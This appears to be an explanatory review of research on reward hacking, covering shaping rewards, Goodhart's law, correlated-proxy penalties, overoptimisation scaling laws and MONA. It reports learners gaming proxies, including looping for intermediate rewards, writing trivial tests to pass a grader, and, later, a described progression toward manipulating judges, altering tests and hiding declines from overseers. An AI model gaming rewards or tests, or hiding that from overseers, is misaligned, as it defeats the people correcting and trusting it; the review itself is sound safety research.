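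Many tasks have the first property because success ends them. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a patient might resist the urge to wash their hands, first for a minute and then for increasingly long periods. If the therapist's learned reward function rewards each short success, the therapist could get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever, because a cured patient no longer needs therapy. The company would probably notice and fix this, but another intermediate step could then cause the same problem.

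Marklund and colleagues also apply the argument to shutting down an AI system. If people want the system to switch itself off and reward it for steps in that direction, it can get more reward by repeating those steps and never finishing. These cases are hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state example. They expect the problem to be more widespread but leave a general proof to future work.

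### How people's choices can produce the error

Designers can make this mistake by hand, but a learned reward can also contain it without anyone intending it. The method that Christiano and colleagues used assumes that people choose between clips by adding up the reward in each. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the probability that someone prefers the first clip is

e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

People often also consider what will happen after the clip. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot in a grid with treasure in one corner. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, both contain zero reward, so the formula predicts no preference, but people are likely to choose the clip in which the robot gets closer.

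Marklund and colleagues therefore suppose that people add the value of the clip's final state to the rewards within it. In the three-state example, consider two clips that start in the common state, one of which ends in the intermediate state while the other stays in the common state. People strongly prefer the first because its final state has a value 17.8 higher. An algorithm that leaves out the final state's value can fit this preference only by making the intermediate state's reward 17.8 higher.

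With unlimited comparisons of this kind, linking all the states, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). Measured from the common state, the learner earns 17.8 per step for staying in the intermediate state and about 1.2 for going round. With ε = 1/30, staying earns more than going round for any true goal reward above about 1.04.

Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the learned reward becomes a mixture. That may not be enough, since a β of 0.09 already changes the best policy in the example. Van Roy describes a more direct remedy, fitting a reward function and a value function to the same choices so that the algorithm can attribute part of a preference to the expected future.

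### Learners that stopped short of the goal

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined human demonstrations with rewards learned from comparisons between clips of play in nine games. In most runs, a program with access to the game score made the comparisons. In others, people made them and were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip.

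The people still tried to guide the learner by preferring clips in which it seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the learner repeated the same useless behaviour. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learner sometimes did better by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. Human labels led to clearly worse scores than the program's labels in three games and better scores in only one, *Beamrider*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, part of the difference came from ordinary labelling mistakes.

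Ibarz and colleagues also took the learned reward from successful runs, froze it, and trained new learners on it. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the learned reward rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed. Marklund and colleagues attribute two of these failures to conflation. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learner has to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, it moved left and right below a suspect's window and rarely jumped up to catch him.

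Both cases look like the three-state trap, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. The frozen rewards seem to come from runs in which the program compared the clips using only the points scored within each one, so its comparisons couldn't have counted expected future points as points scored. Ibarz and colleagues suggest instead that the learned reward was imprecise over short periods and the learner exploited rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment.

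They found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. If people keep comparing clips, they can mark down a bad habit once it becomes common. Similarly, when Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons for *Pong* only at the start of training, some learners avoided losing points but never scored, repeating the same rally endlessly. Continued feedback is therefore a safeguard, but it depends on people disliking what the learner does. The reward pits appeared while people were still giving feedback, because people's preferences had helped create the pits.

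The best-known case of a learner that never finishes comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learner trained on the game's score. It circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

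DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that isn't potential-based. The environment has both dangerous properties, because the boat can finish a race only once but can hit the same targets repeatedly. However, the game gave no direct reward for progress round the course. The case shows what can happen when rewards for steps largely replace the reward for the goal, but it provides little evidence about the effect of adding a small reward for steps to a large reward for finishing.

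### When the learned reward is an advantage

People may also judge how good each action was. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the learner reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, but most people would prefer the first. Each step away uses a move and makes the remaining route one move longer, so its advantage under the best policy is −2, while a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0.

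*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens if people choose by total advantage while the algorithm assumes they choose by total reward. The algorithm then learns an estimate of the advantage, and the learner trains on it as if it were the reward.

If the estimate is exact, this mistake doesn't change the best policy, because the learner gets the same rewards as from a perfect potential in the corridor, which are 0 for a best action and less for any other. In the three-state example, staying in the intermediate state has an advantage of −1 − 19/32, or about −1.59, so the learner has no reason to stay.

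The two assumptions about people can predict exactly the same choices, even though this result seems to contradict that of Marklund and colleagues. If two clips start in the same state and the actions have predictable effects, the difference in total advantage equals the difference in reward plus final value. The results differ because Marklund and colleagues' algorithm scores each state, so the learner earns the same amount for arriving in the intermediate state as for staying there. Knox and colleagues' algorithm scores each action in each state, so "stay" can have a low score of its own. Letting the learned reward depend on the action may therefore prevent some of the harm.

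Using an estimated advantage as the reward can still teach the wrong behavior. When two clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change which clip has the higher total, so people's choices don't determine the constant. In the task where each step costs 1, a step away from the goal and a step back have a total advantage of −2. If every score is 1.5 too high, this loop earns +1, and the learner can repeat it forever. If the scores are too low, the learner can end a task when it should continue.

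Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in 90 small grid tasks, using choices generated by their own model of human preferences. They compared treating each action's estimated advantage as a reward with simply taking the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two approaches performed differently in only 75 tests. In 73 of these, the result depended, as the researchers had predicted, on whether the best available loop had a positive or negative total and whether the task was one that the learner should finish. In the other two, both approaches were nearly optimal.

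Knox and colleagues call the mistake "surprisingly less harmful" than it appears. On a separate set of 100 tasks, Q-learning learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for the extra steps, also helps determine the constant. But they warn that an arbitrary preference for ending or continuing the task often remains. Choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage is simpler, since adding a constant doesn't change which action that is.

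### Errors that do no harm, or even help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, challenge the assumption that every wrong reward is harmful. They study policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that earn more than average. In their theory, the learner gives one complete answer to one fixed question and receives one reward. Under their simplest assumptions, an answer's score in the policy grows at the rate

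probability of the answer × (its reward − the current average reward)

Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and has a probability of 30%, and all the others earn −1. The average reward is −0.44. The best answer's score grows at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144, and the mediocre answer's at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost all the time and rarely gets a chance to learn from the best one.

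If the designer wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, its score starts to fall and the best answer's score rises. The error therefore speeds up learning. Shang and colleagues sort errors by effects of this kind:

| Error in the proxy reward | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer earns more than the best one | Harmful, because the learner may settle on the bad answer |
| A bad answer earns a middling reward and is more likely than the best one | Harmful, because learning may stall |
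| A wrong reward is still below the learner's starting average | Usually benign, unless the answer is actually the best one |
| A very unlikely answer earns the wrong reward | Benign |
| A mediocre answer earns a low reward and is more likely than the best one | Can be beneficial |

The time saved by a beneficial error provably can grow without limit as the best answer becomes less likely at the start. An error on an unlikely answer is guaranteed to stay harmless only if that answer's starting probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so a long enough run could still find and exploit a rare mistake. Whether an error helps or harms also depends on how the learner represents the answers. If the mediocre and best answers have similar features, learning the mediocre one need not get in the way of learning the best one.

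Shang and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave partial credit of 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave 1 only if it followed both. When one instruction was noticeably easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could lead it to learn both. When the model was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start, both rewards usually worked well. There were exceptions, including cases where the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit and the stricter reward failed.

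They also used the theory to improve a standard test of learned rewards, which counts how often the reward ranks the better answer first. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer's reward is below the average for the model's answers. Across 13 learned rewards and four language models, it was usually a better predictor of improvement after training than the standard test. But its correlations with improvement stayed below 0.4, and some were negative, so the theory explains only part of what makes a reward useful.

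These results don't rule out the three-state trap. The theory has no sequence of states, so a learner can't earn a reward for progress and then go back to earn another. In the experiment, partial credit slows or blocks learning, but following both instructions still earns the most reward. In the three-state trap, the wrong policy earns the most reward under the proxy, so better training makes the learner more likely to find that policy.

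In both theories, though, an intermediate reward's size relative to the average matters. In the three-state example, the intermediate reward changes the best policy exactly when it exceeds the average reward from going round. Shang and colleagues compare it with the learner's average reward at the start of training, which may be much lower. An intermediate reward could therefore be too small to change the best policy but still large enough to attract an inexperienced learner.

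### Measuring the harm in realistic tasks

An experiment could settle much of this by adding the same progress reward, at several sizes, to many realistic tasks. Each task would need a true reward that researchers can measure reliably, such as the number of cups a simulated robot shelves. Researchers would compare each progress reward with the true reward alone and with the same signal given as a change in potential. They would need to continue training long after the learner first appears successful, since it may take a while to discover a loop that collects the progress reward repeatedly.

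The experiment should vary the two dangerous properties separately. For example, one version could reward every lift of the same cup and another only the first, while a delay before the next cup arrives would control how often the robot can finish. If small rewards for lifting cause large losses mainly when both properties are present, Marklund and colleagues are right about the cause, and designers could check for those properties in advance. If losses stay small even when both are present, the hopeful view would be a reasonable guide in practice. If rewarding only the first lift also does damage, the learner is more likely to be stalling on partial success than looping.

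A second measurement would show how much conflation people's choices produce. In a task where researchers know both r and V\*, they could collect human comparisons, learn a reward from them, and estimate β. They could do this once with scores for states and once with scores for actions, using clips of different lengths. Marklund and colleagues doubt that a learned reward would be an exact mixture of r and V\* in a realistic task, so the researchers would have to report how well the mixture fits. They would also need many groups of people to avoid a limitation in Ibarz and colleagues' study, which had only one human-labelled run per game for comparing learned rewards with true scores.

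## Whether a proxy still tracks the true reward after optimisation

Designers usually choose a proxy because it has correlated with the true reward in the past. But training on the proxy changes the policy, and the new policy leads to new situations where that correlation may not hold. Netflix's surrogate index predicted the results of past experiments well, but nobody had trained the versions tested in those experiments to raise the index.

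The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. People usually take Goodhart's law to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that as training raises the proxy return, the true return will rise at first and then fall.

The true reward falls only if its relationship to the early signals changes, as can happen when a service raises second-day visits by sending reminders. Ordinary over-crediting doesn't cause such a fall, because podcasts with stronger early signals are still better on average, just by less than the signals suggest.

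### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that are safe however hard a learner optimises them. Let J(π) be the true return of policy π and Ĵ(π) its proxy return. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′) and J(π) > J(π′)

A proxy is unhackable if moving to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return, though it may leave it unchanged.

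Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though its true reward is lower, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided cleaning each room is all-or-nothing. Skipping the kitchen loses only 1 in true reward, which can cancel the gain from cleaning another room but never exceed it.

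The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic one day in ten earns 0.1 under both rewards, while cleaning the kitchen every day earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. The attic policy therefore has the higher proxy reward, even though its true reward is much lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite Markov decision process, if a learner can use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same return. The argument is simplest if the learner can toss a coin at the start and then follow either the best or the worst policy. By varying the odds, it can match any given policy's true return or its proxy return. If the two matches need different odds, then odds halfway between them give a policy that is better than the given one by one reward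 and worse by the other, so the proxy is hackable. For an unhackable proxy, the two odds must therefore always be equal, so both rewards rank all policies alike.

A proxy is unhackable if raising the proxy return never lowers the true return. Potential-based shaping meets this condition because it changes every policy's return by the same amount, but few other proxies do. Limiting the learner to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help. If the learner chooses from a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward and doesn't give them all the same return.

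The definition is probably too strict to guide design. A proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, even if training would never reach either one. A policy with a low proxy return and a very high true return can create such a pair, although Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that optimising a proxy is safe, but it doesn't establish how often or how soon optimisation does harm.

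### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall in true reward geometrically. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state, so each reward function defines a direction in which the return rises fastest. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat sides, and each corner corresponds to a policy without randomness.

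If the directions of the true and proxy rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, a learner that starts inside the solid and follows the proxy also raises the true return at first. Eventually it hits a side and has to turn along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and this direction may lower the true return.

The podcast service illustrates this if we add dull shows, which bring no clicks or listening, to the catchy and lasting ones. As before, 100 recommendations of catchy shows bring 12 clicks and 30 days of listening, while 100 of lasting shows bring 6 clicks and 70 days. The service starts by splitting 300 recommendations evenly among the three kinds, then shifts the split in the direction that increases clicks fastest.

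| | Catchy | Lasting | Dull | Clicks | Days of listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 18 | 100 |
| No dull shows left | 200 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 130 |
| Most clicks | 300 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 90 |

At first, catchy shows replace dull ones, and both clicks and listening increase. Once the dull shows are gone, the only way to get more clicks is to replace lasting shows with catchy ones, and listening falls below where it started.

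Clicks also rise only half as fast on the second stretch, for the same distance moved. This slowdown is general on the steepest path, and Karwowski and colleagues use it as a warning sign. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. Training should stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

[Ĵ(πᵢ₊₁) − Ĵ(πᵢ)] / (distance between the occupancy measures) < sin θ × (the steepest possible rate)

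Beyond this point, at least one true reward within the angle θ would start to fall. In the podcast example, the angle is about 65 degrees, and its sine is 0.9. The second stretch has 0.5 of the steepest rate, which is below 0.9, so the service stops at 130 days. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 25 degrees would continue, because 0.5 is above that angle's sine of 0.42, and end up with 90 days. Even the 130 days from stopping correctly is well short of the 210 that 300 lasting shows would bring.

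Karwowski and colleagues looked for such falls in small simulated tasks, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to make proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Falls therefore don't need a special environment, but this figure doesn't estimate how often they occur in practice, because designers don't pick proxies at random. Early stopping prevented every fall when it was given the correct angle, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

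John Wentworth, commenting on a blog post that introduced the paper *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* under the same title, objected that the theory leaves out the main problem. If a proxy is within ε of the true utility everywhere, optimising it gives a result within 2ε of the best. But in the usual examples of Goodhart's law, the proxy is accurate in familiar conditions and fails completely in new ones. When the British offered a bounty for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the number of dead snakes no longer reflected progress in getting rid of them.

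One of the researchers largely accepted this. The researchers' angle between two rewards counts all states and actions equally, but the rewards may seem close only because they agree in the situations people have seen so far. A designer who estimates the angle from those situations could therefore get a figure that is far too small.

### Correlation under a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) choose a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, and measure the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards over the states and actions that this policy visits. The proxy can be completely wrong elsewhere. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

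In one of their tasks, a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is based on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are clearly correlated under ordinary driving. But a learner trained to maximise average speed blocks the on-ramps, so cars already on the motorway go fast while those on the ramp wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under ordinary driving gave no information about it.

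Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let g be the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy. The gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) × [g − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's visits to state-action pairs have moved from the reference policy's. It equals the average ratio of new to reference visit frequency, taken under the new policy, minus 1.

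The factor √(1 − r²) scales the penalty for moving away from the old policy, and is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5. Suppose a new policy visits only the half of the old situations with the highest proxy rewards, each twice as often as before. Then χ² = 2 − 1 = 1, and if the proxy rewards are normally distributed, g is about 0.8. With r = 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least (0.8 − 0.44)/0.9 ≈ 0.40 standard deviations. With r = 0.5, the bound is about −0.13, so the new policy could be worse than the old one.

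A correlation of 0.5 is thus a poor justification for optimising a proxy, although it is quite good for forecasting. If the relationship between the proxy and the true reward stayed the same in the new mix of situations, the expected gain in true reward would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The guaranteed gain is lower because the proxy might be most misleading in the half of the situations that the new policy prefers. If the new policy reaches any situation that the reference policy never reached, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

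### Why the penalty is on visits

Developers who train chatbots on human preferences already penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, but they measure this by comparing output probabilities. In tasks with many steps, a small change in these probabilities can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a system that controls a diabetic patient's insulin. Its proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the system learns to give slightly less each time. Each dose is close to what the reference policy would give, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states detects this drift. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a lower bound of this kind in general.

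The choice of χ² also matters because it penalises behaviour that used to be rare much more heavily than the usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old frequencies. A situation that becomes 100 times as common contributes about 4.6 to the KL average and 99 to χ².

The researchers compared these penalties on five tasks, with five runs per method. The table gives the median true reward for the χ² versions. For the chatbot, which gives one answer to each prompt, the two penalties are the same.

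| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
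| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | 16.94 | – |

Training on the proxy alone gave poor results on every task. The penalty on visits beat the reference policy on every task, while the penalty on action probabilities failed on two. In the insulin task, penalising visits recovered most of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought, but in the pandemic task it recovered only about a tenth.

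These are good results for proxies known to cause trouble. However, each figure comes from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose it that way. The formula suggests a strength, but using it requires an estimate of r, which requires at least some measurements of the true reward under the reference policy.

### Training against the worst case and repairing the proxy

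Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go a step further. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the learner to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They find that the worst possible gain in true reward is

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

For the policy with g = 0.8 and χ² = 1, this gives 0.46 when r = 0.9 and −0.12 when r = 0.5. Both figures are slightly better than those from the bound by Laidlaw and colleagues, because a large proxy gain now accounts for part of the distance. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy gain is √(1 − r²)/r, which is 0.48 when r = 0.9 and 1.73 when r = 0.5, so the method is much more conservative when the proxy is weak.

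Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in all the environments they tested, and higher and steadier average returns over a wide range of correlations. A method trained on the worst case should improve worst-case returns, so the improvement in average returns is more encouraging. Both results depend on the true reward being in the assumed set. Their version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features also shows which weights would do the most damage, so a designer can judge whether that worst case is plausible.

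Another response is to collect new evidence where the old correlation has broken down. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction to add to it. They train a policy on the current reward, ask whether a complete attempt by this policy is better than one by a reference policy, use the answers to update the correction, and repeat. In the traffic task, the first comparisons would be between blocked on-ramps and ordinary driving.

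When an answer about which of two attempts is better contradicts the proxy, it doesn't show whether to raise the better attempt's reward or lower the worse one's. The method favours lowering the worse attempt's reward, on the theory that most harmful proxies reward something too highly. It also discourages changes wherever the proxy already agrees with the answers. Both biases fade during training, in case the theory is wrong.

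On a set of reward-hacking tasks, this approach matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the comparisons came from a mathematical model of human choice, so the experiments don't show how well real people would spot a harmful strategy. People may find a slow drift in glucose much harder to recognise than blocked on-ramps.

### Measuring the decline

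The most direct evidence comes from measuring the true reward as optimisation gets stronger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) did this for language models, using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled the data for training proxy reward models. The researchers then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

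With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and the amount of data it learned from. If α = 1 and β = 0.3, for instance, the score peaks at 3.1 when d is about 10 and is back to zero when d is about 28. Larger language models started from a higher level and gained less from optimisation, but the gap that opened up between proxy and gold scores was very similar. This is mild evidence against the idea that a more capable model always exploits a given proxy more, at least over the range they tested.

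Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula fitted the models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, about as well as a quadratic curve in d did. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

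More data should allow more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the task as picking the best of many answers whose true rewards are independent random draws from a bell curve. If M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

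√min(log M, K)

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%. The formula also implies that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow in line with log M, because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

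All these curves use a model or program as the judge. Laidlaw and colleagues left out one comparison in their chatbot experiment because the large reward model they treated as the true reward could itself be hacked with enough optimisation. Past some point, a rising gold score may therefore not mean a better answer, and actual quality could start to fall earlier than the curves show.

### Fixed objectives and very capable optimisers

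The learners in these experiments have limited capabilities. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what happens when an extremely capable learner has an objective fixed in advance. Their earlier three-state example showed that a small reward for an intermediate step can ruin a policy, but here they consider any objective that scores outcomes.

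Marklund and colleagues compare two extremes. At one extreme, a policy that knows nothing about the world is useless but harmless, like a robot with random controls that falls over and lies there. At the other, a very capable agent maximises an arbitrary objective and rearranges the world to suit it, which destroys most of what people value. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

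To stay above the threshold, the proxy has to contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to reach if it tried. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the best outcome, and an arbitrary objective yields about 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits. If each outcome is attainable in only one environment in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A choice between two options provides at most one bit, so a designer relying on such choices would need at least 4 billion of them.

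The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly, not just identify one good outcome.

This result assumes that the agent knows its environment and maximises the proxy perfectly, and that the designer sets the objective before the agent learns about the environment and never revises it. It also assumes that what people value is independent of what turns out to be possible. The most questionable assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a similar one. Real preferences aren't like that, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most blackouts.

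Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, in which outcomes are grouped by reward. They argue that p can still be tiny if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But if a capable agent could nearly always reach some broad group, such as outcomes where the power stays on and nobody gets hurt, p is close to 1 and the minimum falls to about 4 bits. The conclusion depends on how finely human values distinguish between possible outcomes, which the theorems don't establish.

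More hopefully, the paper also shows that, under a mild condition, there is always a proxy that beats the harmless baseline when optimised to a limited degree, however little information the designer can supply. Revising the objective as the agent acts might also help, but the theorems don't cover this case.

### Two outlooks

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 study of learning from human preferences, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of AI taking over within three years, according to Forbes Australia (*'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

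Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that any practical grader compresses a complicated goal into a simple score, so it can give a valid proof and a convincing fake the same score. Optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce. They describe a progression from long or flattering answers to invented reasoning, then to manipulating the judge, and finally to altering the tests themselves. They also cite evidence that models which learn harmless-looking shortcuts can go on to deceive people in other tasks. They present the overall account as a hypothesis, and gaming a test is still far less than taking control from people.

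In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines when a proxy must fail. He builds on a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the true utility depends on many features and the proxy measures only some of them. Resources in their model are limited, so maximising the proxy eventually drives every unmeasured feature to its lowest possible level.

That isn't always harmful. In one of Neth's examples, the features are happiness x and beauty y, true utility is x + y, and the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so true utility is about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started with 3 of each feature, for a utility of 6, but a slight gain if it started with 2 of each, for a utility of 4.

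Neth identifies two conditions that separate such cases. If every ideal state includes more than the minimum of some unmeasured feature, maximising the proxy can't reach the ideal. If the present state has more than the minimum of some unmeasured feature, and every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present, maximising the proxy is eventually worse than doing nothing. Neth finds both conditions plausible in many real cases, though the harm depends on facts that people can investigate. The result concerns the long run and doesn't establish how soon the harm begins.

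One remedy Neth considers is to stop optimising when results start getting worse, which requires knowing only whether the true reward is rising or falling. This remedy works slowly when the true reward is delayed. A podcast service that updates its system daily would make 60 more updates before it saw the full results of the first bad one. The remedy is even less suited to Christiano's concern, because a model that can game its grading can also hide the decline, and because the remedy assumes that people can still switch the system off.

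### Measuring true reward at increasing strength

A larger version of the experiment by Gao and colleagues could resolve much of this. Researchers would train systems on the same proxy with different amounts of optimisation, from barely changed to fully optimised, and measure the true reward of each. They would need a measure that the systems can't easily influence, such as 60-day listening or whether repaired software still works months later. The tasks should also involve many steps, because a penalty on action probabilities is most likely to fail there.

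Before training, the researchers should record the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and use it to predict how far the trained policy can safely move from the reference policy. If the true reward usually falls only beyond that distance, Laidlaw and colleagues have found a usable safety test. If it often falls sooner, the correlation must have come from too few measurements or from overly ordinary situations.

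Repeating the experiment with more capable models would test the more alarming claims. If the true reward levels off at about the same point for all of them, over-optimisation mostly wastes effort, and designers can find the limit by trial. If stronger models reach the peak earlier and fall further under the same fixed proxy, that would support Marklund and colleagues' claims. Adding a third group, whose proxies people correct during training, would show whether the corrections can keep up with what the models learn to exploit.

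## Whether people should judge an action before or after its results

People can correct a bad proxy only if they can tell good behaviour from bad, and that depends partly on when they judge it. Suppose an AI assistant advises someone to accept a job offer. If it asks for a rating straight away, the person has to guess how the job will turn out. A year later they will know, but the assistant's developers can't wait a year for every rating.

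When people approve an action before seeing its results, their approval is a fast signal that includes a forecast of those results. Even an algorithm that doesn't mistake this forecast for reward relies on it being right. Two papers from January 2025 give opposite advice on when people should judge an action. In the Google DeepMind paper, people judge each step before anyone has seen its results, because a learner that pursues results may learn to fake them. In the Princeton University paper, people judge afterwards, because a learner may learn to raise false hopes to win approval.

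### Approval in place of planning

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In the single-step kind, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In the multi-step kind, the learner needs at least two steps, such as disabling a sensor and then doing something the sensor would have detected. People find the multi-step kind harder to notice because the early steps can undermine the checks on the later ones.

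MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state, the learner picks the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The learner ignores all later rewards, which amounts to setting γ = 0. It can still carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer approves of each step.

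MONA's formula closely resembles HuRL's, with the overseer's judgement in place of the heuristic. But HuRL raises its mixing weight λ during training, while MONA in effect keeps it at 0 so that the learner can't pick up a plan from experience that the overseer doesn't understand.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if r_A equals the expected value of the next state under the best policy, and that it does at least as well as an expert if r_A equals that value under the expert's policy. If the overseer is wrong, however, no later reward corrects the mistake, and no deduction cancels it as one would in potential-based shaping.

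### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In two of them, they used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model from 2024, on two-step tasks.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model was told to score the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as checking that an empty list gives an empty list, and programs that always returned an empty list. These programs earned a high reward but did badly on the researchers' hidden tests. Over ten runs, MONA earned less reward but did better on the hidden tests.

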